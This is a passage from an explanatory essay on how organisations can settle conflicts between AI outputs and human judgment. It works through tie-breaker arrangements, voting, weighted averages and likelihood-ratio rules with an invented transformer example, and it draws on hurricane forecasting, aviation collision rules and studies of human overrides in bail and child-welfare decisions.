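At 34% and 20%, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* is about 0.63. A *d′* of 0 would mean that a person could not tell good advice from bad, and a *c* of 0 would mean no leaning toward accepting or refusing advice. On average, then, people were weak at telling good advice from bad and clearly tended to refuse advice.

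In the tie-breaker arrangement, the second person solves the case, and no one has to sort good advice from bad. People can often solve a case better than they can judge a machine's answer to it. The advantage holds because the AI was right more often than wrong, with correct answers in 77% of all cases. Of every 100 cases, there were 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong.

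### Whether the people improve on the AI

Those figures can be used to test whether either arrangement is better than always taking the AI's answer, which is a harder test than the one in the paper's headline. The calculation needs only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree, every method gives the same answer.

| How disagreements are settled | AI right (21 in 100 cases) | AI wrong (13 in 100 cases) | Settled correctly |
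|---|---|---|---|
| First person's answer always stands | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Person decides after seeing AI advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Tie-breaker decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| AI's answer always stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On these averages, the tie-breaker settles no more disagreements correctly than the AI would alone. The person and the AI also agreed on a correct answer in about 56 of every 100 cases. Including those cases, overall accuracy is 69% for people alone, 73% to 74% for the advisor arrangement, and 77% for both the tie-breaker arrangement and the AI alone. These figures are rounded averages over very different tasks, and they put the gap between the advisor and tie-breaker arrangements at 3.5 points, compared with 4.45 in the full analysis, so they can't rule out a difference of about a point in either direction.

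The paper's comparison with AI alone on each dataset fits this reading. The tie-breaker arrangement narrowed the gap where the advisor arrangement did worse than the AI, and widened the lead where the advisor arrangement did better. An organisation that adopts the tie-breaker arrangement because it beats AI advice could therefore still do worse than if it had let the AI decide.

Which of these happens depends on how accurate the people are. The break-even point follows from the fact that the final answer differs from the AI's only when two people have both contradicted it. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *a*, each person is right with probability *h*, and all errors are independent.

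- Two people rescue a case when the AI is wrong and both of them are right. The probability is (1 − *a*)*h*².
- They spoil a case when the AI is right and both of them are wrong. The probability is *a*(1 − *h*)².

The arrangement beats the AI if it rescues more cases than it spoils, so if *h*²(1 − *a*) > *a*(1 − *h*)². Dividing and taking the square root gives

*h*/(1 − *h*) > √(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, *a*/(1 − *a*) is 4 and its square root is 2, so each person must be right more than two-thirds of the time. People who are less accurate than the AI can still improve on it, because two of them must agree to overrule it.

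A similar condition holds for the advisor arrangement, where one person rescues a case by judging it correctly at first and then rejecting wrong advice, and spoils a case by judging it incorrectly at first and then rejecting right advice. If people reject 80% of wrong advice and 66% of right advice, as in the pooled data, rescues outnumber spoiled cases only if *h*/(1 − *h*) exceeds 0.825 × *a*/(1 − *a*).

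| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy people need for the tie-breaker arrangement to beat it | Accuracy a person needs for the advisor arrangement to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 77% |
| 90% | 75% | 88% |
| 95% | 81% | 94% |
| 99% | 91% | just under 99% |

The last column assumes that people would treat advice from an AI that is 99% accurate as they treated advice in these datasets, which is too pessimistic if they learn how accurate it is. But a person who does follow advice this selectively must be almost as accurate as the AI to improve on the AI alone.

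By the formula, the tie-breaker arrangement would do worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews but better on book reviews. On hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time, so people would have needed to be right about 72% of the time for the arrangement to match it. They were right 51% of the time, which puts the arrangement at about 70%, 17 points below the AI, although it still beat the advisor arrangement by a wide margin. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, which puts the arrangement at about 95%, better than either alone.

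These thresholds are too lenient because they assume that errors are independent. With people at 69% and the AI at 77%, the formula predicts that the arrangement will beat the AI by between 3 and 4 points, because in every 100 cases two people would correct about 11 of the AI's errors and overturn about 7 of its correct answers. In the pooled data, both figures were about 6. Most of the shortfall came from having fewer corrections than predicted. After one person had correctly contradicted the AI, a second did so only 47% of the time, rather than the 69% that independence implies. Some of this gap comes from averaging over different tasks, but much of it probably comes from cases that mislead both people and AI.

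In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) modelled how such correlations change the result. The arrangement beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people over a narrower range of accuracies as people's decisions became more like each other's and more like the AI's. When both correlations were high, that range vanished, and an AI that was more accurate than the people did best alone. In the extreme case, the tie-breaker always repeats the first person's answer, so the first person in effect decides alone and must be more accurate than the AI for the arrangement to beat it. If the AI is 80% accurate, the accuracy people need can therefore rise from 67% towards 80% as their errors overlap more.

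The companion paper mainly compares the arrangement with that majority vote, which an organisation might otherwise use for difficult decisions. On six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that replacing one of the three people with an AI raised accuracy by up to 10 points and required 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The substitution helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the average person, provided the errors are independent. An organisation that already pays for second and third human opinions therefore has a stronger case for the arrangement than one that now lets an AI decide.

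An organisation with records of past cases and their outcomes doesn't need the formula. It can have two people judge each case separately, then pick out the cases in which both contradicted the AI. If the people were right in more than half of these, overruling the AI whenever both disagreed with it would have been more accurate than following the AI alone, whatever the correlations. If a missed event does more harm than a false alarm, the organisation should weight the cases by the harm each error would cause before comparing them.

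### What the simulations leave out

The simulation took its tie-breaking judgments from the 10 datasets, where people were judging ordinary cases and did not know that anyone had disagreed. A real tie-breaker receives only disputed cases and will soon notice. Knowing that a colleague and a machine disagreed on every case may make the tie-breaker more careful, or more inclined to side with the colleague. A department could limit this by mixing some undisputed cases into the queue and hiding both earlier answers.

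The datasets also gave people and AI largely the same material, such as an image or a defendant's record, so they offer little evidence about operational context, which is often the reason for having a person decide. In the invented example, the first operator knows that the temperature sensor is new. If a colleague at another desk breaks the tie without knowing this, the decision could miss the one fact that neither system had. The utility should tell the colleague that the sensor is new but withhold the operator's conclusion, so that the colleague can still judge separately.

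The paper also did not test conflicts between two AI systems. When two equally accurate systems give opposite yes-or-no answers, each is right half the time, so a person who judged the case beforehand needs to be right in only slightly more than half of these disagreements to be useful. If one system is clearly better, the person must be right more often. For example, if the systems' errors are independent, one that is right 90% of the time will be right in 69% of its disagreements with one that is right 80% of the time. The person would have to be right in more than 69% of those cases, which are likely to be harder than average.

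### Choosing what to display

A utility that can't afford a tie-breaker still controls what the operator sees and when. The cheapest improvement is to have her record her judgment before she sees any AI output. Berger and colleagues' results suggest she may then cling to it, but the record lets the utility check whether her independent judgment is accurate enough to be useful.

Merging several outputs into one summary makes a screen easier to read but can remove the dissent that makes people hesitate. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend keeping minority views visible and laying out the advisors' reasons so that users can compare them. In their data, however, a visible dissenter makes people less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. A display could address this by showing how often similar votes were right in the past, so that the operator doesn't treat a 4–1 vote like an even split.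 None of these studies tested such a display.

In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba made a panel of three advisors seem more human by giving them faces, names and a conversational tone, and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance. In the skin cancer dataset with the most dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve on the advice alone.

A more thorough change is to stop recommending a single action. GridOptions, a tool from the grid operator TenneT, suggests ways to relieve overloaded power lines by changing how parts of the network connect so that current takes different routes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission operator deployed in a control room. It searches for a range of good, distinct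 options and sets out evidence for and against each, so the operator compares them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this design draws on operators' expertise and mitigates over-reliance and under-reliance. The reasoning is plausible, because operators can't approve a verdict by habit if the screen doesn't show one, but they cite no measurement of operators' decisions with and without the design. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that, in work with GridOptions, even simple network changes were shown to be able to cut line congestion by 10% to 20%. That figure measures how useful the actions are, and would be the same if the tool had displayed only its top recommendation. The format also takes longer to read, which matters when an alarm leaves operators only minutes to act.

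For the invented transformer, such a screen would show two options. Under "take out of service", it would list the high oil temperature in favour and the normal load and sound against. Under "leave in service", it would list the 10% base rate in favour and the cost of a failure, four times that of an outage, against. Each option would also need an empty line where the operator could note that the temperature sensor was new that morning.

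## Combining the outputs by a rule fixed in advance

The utility can choose a rule for combining the outputs beforehand, test it on past alarms and have software apply it, so that the operator doesn't have to weigh the evidence on her screen in her head. Fixing the rule in advance also stops people from looking at the outputs first and then picking the method that gives the answer they prefer. The simplest rules need only labels, while the most demanding one needs calibrated probabilities, a base rate and some idea of how much evidence the systems share.

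### Votes and plain averages

A majority vote treats all systems as equally accurate, assumes that their errors are independent and ignores how confident each one is. It works well when these assumptions hold. For example, three independent systems that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 90% of the time. But if one system is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and the organisation would do better to use the best system alone. With two systems, a vote can't settle a disagreement.

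Voting also discards weak warnings that are strong when combined. Suppose three systems in the invented example, each with independent evidence, all put the chance of failure at 20%. Under the utility's 25% threshold, the vote to leave the transformer in service is unanimous. Yet each output is double the 10% base rate, and combining them by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as explained below, gives a 56% chance of failure.

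A plain average keeps the strength of each output. For the transformer, the outputs of 70% and 20% average to 45%. Whatever the systems, the average's squared error is never larger than the mean of their squared errors. If the transformer fails, the squared errors of the two outputs are 0.09 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.365, while the squared error of 45% is about 0.30. If it doesn't fail, the mean is 0.265 and the squared error of 45% is about 0.20. The reduction is 0.0625 in both cases, and it grows as the outputs move further apart.

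So averaging is safer than picking a system at random, though it may still do worse than the better system. It is also limited to the range between the outputs. If oil temperature and sound each provide separate evidence of a failure, the chance of failure may be higher than either system estimates, but no average of 70% and 20% can exceed 70%.

### Weights from a track record

An organisation with records of past errors can give more weight to the system whose errors have been smaller. When two systems forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's oil temperature, and their errors are independent and centred on zero, the best weights are inversely proportional to their mean squared errors. Suppose the typical errors are 10 and 12 degrees. The best weights are then 59% and 41%, and the blend has a typical error of 7.7 degrees, compared with 7.8 for equal weights.

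Achieving that small gain requires knowing the true error sizes, which the utility has to estimate from past cases. After 20 cases, the worse system still has about a one-in-five chance of having the better record. Weights estimated from so few cases are, on average, slightly worse than equal weights. The utility would need about 30 cases for estimated weights to match equal weights, or about 110 if the typical errors were 10 and 11 degrees. With more systems, there are more weights to get wrong. Economists often find the same problem and call it the forecast combination puzzle.

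These counts also assume that the systems stay the same, but vendors often replace their models, and a record built on last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's. A sensible default is to start with equal weights and move only part of the way towards the estimated weights as cases accumulate.

Equal weights do badly when one system is much worse than the other. If errors are independent, a plain average beats the better system alone only when the weaker system's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large as the better system's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is realistic for AI systems, the limit falls to 1.30.

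### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The most demanding rule treats each output as evidence that shifts the base rate. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the invented example:

- The 10% base rate has odds of 1/9.
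- System A's 70% has odds of 7/3. That is 21 times the base-rate odds, so its likelihood ratio is 21.
- System B's 20% has odds of 1/4. That is 2.25 times the base-rate odds, so its likelihood ratio is 2.25.

If the two systems' evidence is independent, the combined odds are 1/9 × 21 × 2.25 = 5.25, or a probability of 84%, which is higher than either system's output. Counting hypothetical alarms shows how this can happen.

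| Invented example, 10,000 alarms | Failure follows (1,000) | No failure follows (9,000) | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil temperature like this one | 420 | 180 | 70% |
| Load and sound like this one | 450 | 1,800 | 20% |
| Both | 189 | 36 | 84% |

System B's figure is only 20% because load and sound readings like these are common among harmless alarms. But they occur in 45% of alarms that precede a failure and 20% of harmless ones, so they still make a failure more likely when the oil temperature has already raised concern.

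Independence here means that, among alarms that precede a failure, the temperature pattern doesn't make the load and sound pattern any more or less common, and that the same is true among harmless alarms. The rule also has to count the base rate only once. Both outputs already include it, so multiplying the odds for 70% and 20% counts it twice and gives a probability of 37%.

If the systems largely repeat the same evidence, multiplication counts that evidence twice. The difference between their outputs is then mostly noise, so it is better to average their log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds). The log-odds are 0.85 for System A and −1.39 for System B, and their average is −0.27, or a probability of 43%.

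Most pairs of systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If the two are about equally informative, and their log-likelihood ratios follow bell curves of equal spread with correlation ρ among alarms that end the same way, then

combined log-likelihood ratio = (ln 21 + ln 2.25) / (1 + ρ).

| Correlation ρ (invented example) | Combined probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 71% |
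| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 1 | 43% |

The utility would have to estimate ρ from its own past alarms. It can't use the published correlations between language models' errors, which measure how often the models give wrong answers together.

Every figure in the table is above the 25% threshold, so the operator can order the outage without knowing how much evidence the systems share. If an outage cost 2.4 units instead of 1, the threshold would be 60%, and the choice would depend on the overlap.

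Both outputs are evidence of a coming failure, even though they fall on opposite sides of 50%, because both exceed the base rate. The operator should compare each output with the base rate to see whether it makes a failure more or less likely, then compare the combined figure with the decision threshold to choose what to do. Neither comparison involves the 50% mark. If 30% of such alarms preceded a failure, System B's 20% would be evidence against one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.58, and the same two outputs would combine to 58% instead of 84%.

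Neither calculation applies when one system has already used all the data the other received. If System A had also received the load and sound data, and used them well, the right answer would be its 70%. If System B had also received the temperature, and used it well, the right answer would be its 20%, and the transformer should stay in service. The operator can't tell from the outputs alone whether either case applies, and so needs to know what data each system uses.

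Multiplication also magnifies poor calibration. If only half of the alarms that System A rates at 70% precede a failure, its likelihood ratio is 9 and the combined figure falls from 84% to 69%. Where the utility can't check calibration or overlap, a plain average is safer because it can't produce a figure more extreme than either system's.

### How the rules perform on hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) is a useful example of these rules in practice, because its forecasters combine conflicting models every six hours and the centre publishes the errors. Each official forecast gives a storm's position and wind speed at intervals up to 120 hours ahead. The forecasters use individual models and "consensus" aids that combine several models. One aid, TVCA, is a plain average, while another, HCCA, weights its members by past performance and is designed to correct their biases.

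In 2025, the NHC used AI-based models in live forecasting for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts for that season. The table shows the average distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). "DeepMind" refers to the average of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's model, the only AI weather model in the track comparison.

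| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: HCCA | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 118.4 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 56.7 |
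| 120 hours | 168.5 | 162.4 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 121.3 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model had smaller Atlantic errors than the official forecast at every lead time up to 96 hours. The difference was 15% to 18% between 24 and 72 hours, though Cangialosi and colleagues call it slight. HCCA was best at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage was at the longer lead times and reached 27% at 96 hours.

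The forecasters did improve on the consensus aids. In the Atlantic, their errors were 11% to 18% smaller than those of the plain average, TVCA, and up to 7% smaller than HCCA's, except at 120 hours. Some of that advantage may have come from DeepMind's model. The forecasters could consult it in 2025, but the NHC added it to some of the consensus aids only in 2026, as its operations chief says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Because forecasters combine models to make the official forecast, the comparison can't show how well they would do without models.

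One season is also a small sample. The Atlantic figures rest on 59 forecasts at 120 hours, many for the same storms, and they leave out the first two storms of the year because DeepMind's model wasn't yet available. HCCA beat TVCA at every lead time in 2025, but over 2023–2025 as a whole TVCA was slightly better at the longer lead times, as one would expect if the best weights are hard to estimate.

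The forecasters compared more favourably on wind speed. In the Atlantic, the official and DeepMind errors were within 1.5 knots of each other at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better throughout, by 0.7 to 2.7 knots. Forecasters also did better than the models on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues scored this by dividing the number of correct warnings by the number of cases that were forecast or occurred, so both misses and false alarms lower the score. But the rapid intensification comparison covers 2023–2025, and the centre had used AI models for only one of those seasons.

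The NHC hasn't yet published its verification for 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September, which former NHC branch chief James Franklin compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. Its wind speed forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were the most accurate. The Atlantic will add little to the final figures, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms and only one hurricane there.

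For Pacific tracks several days ahead, one model was so much better than the rest that an equal-weight blend would probably have been less accurate than that model alone. No model had that kind of lead for wind speed, and HCCA's corrected blend was hard to beat.

They also show why weights should be specific to the question. In 2025, the European centre's physics-based model was among the better individual models for Atlantic tracks four and five days ahead, but had little or no skill for wind speed. According to Local 10, its AI counterpart forecast tracks well that season but was worse at wind speed than a simple estimate from climate records. Developers have since introduced a correction that cut the AI model's 2025 wind-speed errors by a factor of three in retrospective tests. With a single weight for both tasks, either model's skill at forecasting tracks would have given it too much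 influence on the combined wind-speed forecast.

Users may care about a forecast's steadiness as well as its average error. A forecast that jumps back and forth every six hours makes it hard to plan an evacuation, and Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts moved around far more than the official one. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An organisation whose decisions are hard to reverse could have its rule move only part of the way towards each new output.

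Forecasts differed more sharply for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm and a different track than the AI forecasts did. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters kept close to DeepMind's model from the first advisory. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said this was because the model had performed well in the past and the physics-based models were inconsistent. Conventional models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana, but the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, as DeepMind's model had predicted, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

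One success doesn't show that following the best model is always right, and Brennan still describes the general approach as a blend of the best models. The forecasters also had more evidence than a short run of good results. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the centre describes testing AI tools with partners before using any of them for operational decisions. But the forecasters lacked an explanation for the model's results, and KJZZ quotes meteorologists who are uneasy because they don't know why it is right or wrong. Past errors are enough to set a model's weight, but a forecaster who doesn't know what caused them has little warning that the model will get the next storm wrong.

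### When there are only seconds to act

Software can calculate 84% in milliseconds, so a shortage of time doesn't by itself rule out combining outputs. But when the outputs are actions that can't be averaged, or when several people must act together without discussing it, the organisation needs a precedence rule, which states in advance which source to follow.

The mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what can happen without a clear rule. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. These systems, known as TCAS, are conventional software that coordinates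 between aircraft so that one climbs while the other descends.

The controller, whose screen didn't show the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions began, and all 71 people on board died.

Germany's air accident investigation bureau reported in 2004 that the immediate causes were the controller noticing the conflict too late and the Tupolev's crew descending against the TCAS instruction. The investigators also blamed the international and national regulations and manuals on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual put keeping a lookout and obeying controllers first and treated TCAS as an additional aid. Each crew could therefore find support in the rules for what it did.

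In November 2003, before the final report appeared, the International Civil Aviation Organization tightened its procedures. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite, and must never manoeuvre against it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS instructions.

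The rule favours TCAS because the units on the two aircraft exchange information directly and select opposite manoeuvres, which a controller can't see. Averaging "climb" and "descend" would have kept both aircraft level and on course to collide. Even a rule that always favoured the controller would have been better than letting each crew choose, as long as the controller's instruction was sound and both crews obeyed it.

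The guidance for industrial sites is less specific. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the source of the earlier generator example, covers the adoption of AI in industrial control systems, from staff training and vendor contracts to testing and monitoring. Nine agencies from seven countries issued it as voluntary guidance that December. To prepare for AI failures, they advise operators to set thresholds at which a process goes back to non-AI systems, for example when AI outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

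The guidance doesn't cover what to do when two AI outputs conflict. Its thresholds might never be reached, because both systems could be performing normally. Its advice to check AI outputs against other sensors helps only if there is time. A utility has to write its own rule for conflicts, for instance by making a disagreement across the 25% threshold a reason to switch to manual control.

The utility also has to decide which state is safe. Disconnecting the invented transformer protects it from damage but may overload the lines that take over its current. If the utility hasn't decided before the alarm sounds, the operator can't tell from the instruction "go to a safe state" whether to disconnect the transformer.

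### When the preferred source is faulty

Fixed precedence is quick and predictable because nobody checks whether the preferred source is right, but this is also its weakness. TCAS, for example, relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. If that altitude is wrong, TCAS may order a manoeuvre that brings the two aircraft closer, and under the rule the pilot must follow it over the instructions of a controller who may have better information.

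The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of relying on one source. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

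The redesign treats a conflict as a sign that something may be broken, and a calculation supports this. Suppose, in the invented example, that System A's input is faulty 1% of the time, and that the two systems fall on opposite sides of the threshold in 5% of cases when the input is sound and 60% when it is faulty. Among 10,000 cases, there would be 495 conflicts with a sound input and 60 with a faulty one, so the chance of a fault rises from 1% overall to about 11% when the systems conflict. A rule that always favours System A changes the result only when the systems conflict, which is when System A is least reliable.

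The utility could reduce this risk by letting System A take precedence only if its input passes an automatic check, such as agreement with a second temperature sensor. If the check fails, the software would use System B's output or the base rate instead. The check has to use a separate measurement, because a second display of the same faulty reading would always agree with it.

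## Adding what the systems do not know

A combination rule can use only the evidence its designers included. In the invented example, multiplying the two systems' likelihood ratios gave an 84% chance of failure, but that figure does not account for a crew having replaced the temperature sensor that morning. The operator has to decide whether to change the estimate because of the new sensor, and by how much.

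### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified exception in a 1954 book comparing experts' judgments with statistical formulas. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should disregard the formula, however good its record, because that record comes from nights when his leg was not broken.

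Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions too often. A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an override because it is easy to verify, the formula doesn't include it, and it nearly always keeps people at home. Most reasons are weaker, such as the man sounding tired on the phone. Suppose a formula predicts 1,000 cinema visits and is right about 900 of them, and 20 of its 100 errors concern people with broken legs. Someone who overrides only those 20 predictions raises the number of correct ones to 920. If she also overrides 80 others on hunches no better than chance, she will make about 73 correct predictions wrong and fix about 7 errors, leaving roughly 850 correct. For a yes-or-no prediction, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

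### What an override has to establish

Before she departs from the combined figure, the operator should be able to answer four questions:

- **What is the fact?** She can confirm in the maintenance log that a crew replaced the sensor. "That reading looks wrong to me" may only restate her disagreement with System A.
- **Did the system already have it?** If System B's developer included the transformer's age, an operator who raises its estimate because the transformer is old counts age twice.
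- **Which output does it undermine?** The new sensor feeds only System A, so System B's output and the base rate still stand. If a crew had switched off the cooling fans, that would affect both systems, because it would explain the hot oil and also change the sound.
- **By how much?** Most new sensors work, so the fact that this one is new weakens System A's evidence without removing it.

### How far a doubtful sensor moves the answer

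If the operator knew the sensor was faulty, its reading would be equally likely whether or not a failure was coming. System A's likelihood ratio would fall from 21 to 1, and the combined odds would be 1/9 × 1 × 2.25 = 0.25, or a probability of 20%. That is below the 25% threshold, so she should leave the transformer in service.

When she only suspects that the sensor is faulty, she needs to know how often working and faulty sensors read high. Suppose a working sensor reads high for 63% of failing transformers and 3% of healthy ones, which gives System A's ratio of 21, and a faulty sensor reads high for 50% of both. Before considering the reading, she puts the chance that the sensor is faulty at 20%.

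1. Among failing transformers, the share of high readings is 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.604.
2. Among healthy transformers, it is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.124.
3. The likelihood ratio of a high reading is 0.604/0.124, or about 4.9.
4. The combined odds are 1/9 × 4.87 × 2.25 = 1.22, or a probability of 55%.

A modest chance that the sensor is faulty removes most of the weight of System A's evidence, because working sensors rarely read high on healthy transformers. Out of every 1,000 healthy transformers, 124 produce high readings, and 100 of those readings come from faulty sensors.

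With a 60% chance of a fault, the shares are 0.4 × 0.63 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.552 and 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.312. Their ratio is about 1.8, and the probability of failure is 31%.

| Chance of a fault before the reading (invented example) | Likelihood ratio of the high reading | Probability of failure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 84% | Take out |
| 5% | 11.7 | 74% | Take out |
| 20% | 4.9 | 55% | Take out |
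| 60% | 1.8 | 31% | Take out |
| 78% | 1.3 | 25% | No difference |
| 100% | 1 | 20% | Leave in service |

The two extreme answers, 84% and 20%, should be weighted by the chance of a fault after the high reading. That reading is itself evidence of a fault and raises the chance from 20% to 45%, so the 84% answer gets a weight of 55% and the 20% answer gets a weight of 45%. The result is 55%. Using the original 20% chance of a fault would give 71%, which is too high because it ignores this evidence.

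The fact that the sensor is new therefore changes the probability a great deal but has much less effect on the decision. The operator should leave the transformer in service only if, before considering the reading, she put the chance of a sensor fault above about 78%. She can get a realistic figure from the maintenance records. If 5 of the last 100 replacement sensors gave false readings on their first day, she should start from 5%, and the sensor's newness would be far too weak a reason to leave the transformer in service.

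### Checking before deciding

Before acting, the operator may also be able to check whether the sensor works. The value of checking is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after the check.

If she starts with a 60% chance that the sensor is faulty, the transformer's chance of failure is 31%. Taking it out of service costs 1 unit and leaving it in has an expected cost of 1.23, so if she decides now she will take it out. To value the check, she first needs the chance that the sensor is faulty given the high reading. System B's evidence alone puts the chance of failure at 20%, so a sound sensor would read high with probability 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.15, and a faulty one with probability 0.5. Given the high reading, the chance that the sensor is faulty is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15), or 83%.

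- If the check finds a fault (83%), the chance of failure is 20%. She leaves the transformer in service at an expected cost of 0.8.
- If the check finds the sensor sound (17%), the chance of failure is 84%. She takes the transformer out at a cost of 1.

The expected cost after checking is 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 1, or about 0.83, so the check is worth up to 0.17 units. This is an upper limit because it assumes the check is free and always right, and that the transformer doesn't fail while she waits. If she had started with a 20% chance of a fault, the same check would be worth at most 0.09 units. It would be worth nothing if she were already certain either way, because no result could change what she does.

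Measuring the oil temperature with a hand-held device is worth more than testing the sensor, because it also supplies the reading that a faulty sensor failed to give. If the device is as accurate as a working sensor, a normal reading would lower the estimated chance of failure to 9%, and taking the measurement would be worth up to 0.46 units in the 60% case.

### Whether the person knows something real

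Few people do this arithmetic when they override a system, and many have no relevant fact to put into it. The clearest evidence comes from American bail hearings, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and may override an algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines whether such overrides add information the algorithm lacks or bring back human mistakes. The data come from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

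Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The researchers offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to highly salient events.

An average over all the judges would have hidden the few who made useful overrides, and a ban would have lost those overrides. But an organisation needs a long record to identify such people. If 100 people each made 20 overrides by tossing a coin, about 6 would get at least 14 right.

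*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect an agency should investigate. For some calls, the software miscalculated inputs about the family's past contact with the agency, so the workers saw a wrong score. They could still look up the correct history in the agency's data system, and the error did less harm because they were free to contradict the score. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers also used their experience and outside information to select cases for investigation when the displayed score was low.

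These errors resemble a faulty sensor, because the workers knew something that cast doubt on a particular input. The result depended on their access to the records behind the score, since the number alone would not have shown them that the history was wrong. A utility that wants its operators to catch bad inputs should therefore show them the temperature, its source and the date the sensor was last replaced, as well as System A's 70%. Because the malfunction occurred during real work, the study is good evidence of how workers behave when the stakes are high, but it doesn't show how often they would be right to override a correctly calculated score.

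A later randomised trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), tested whether workers make better decisions with a score than without one. It took place at a county child-protection agency where teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of the families (*N* = 4,681), the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years, using only past records that the workers could already see. The teams also had the new allegation and whatever they remembered from earlier investigations, and they could ignore the score.

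Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families, about 30%. The teams shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so the improvement didn't come from following the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score no longer had to search through old files and paid more attention to facts the score didn't include, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The gains were concentrated in complex cases and in those where the workers had expressed uncertainty.

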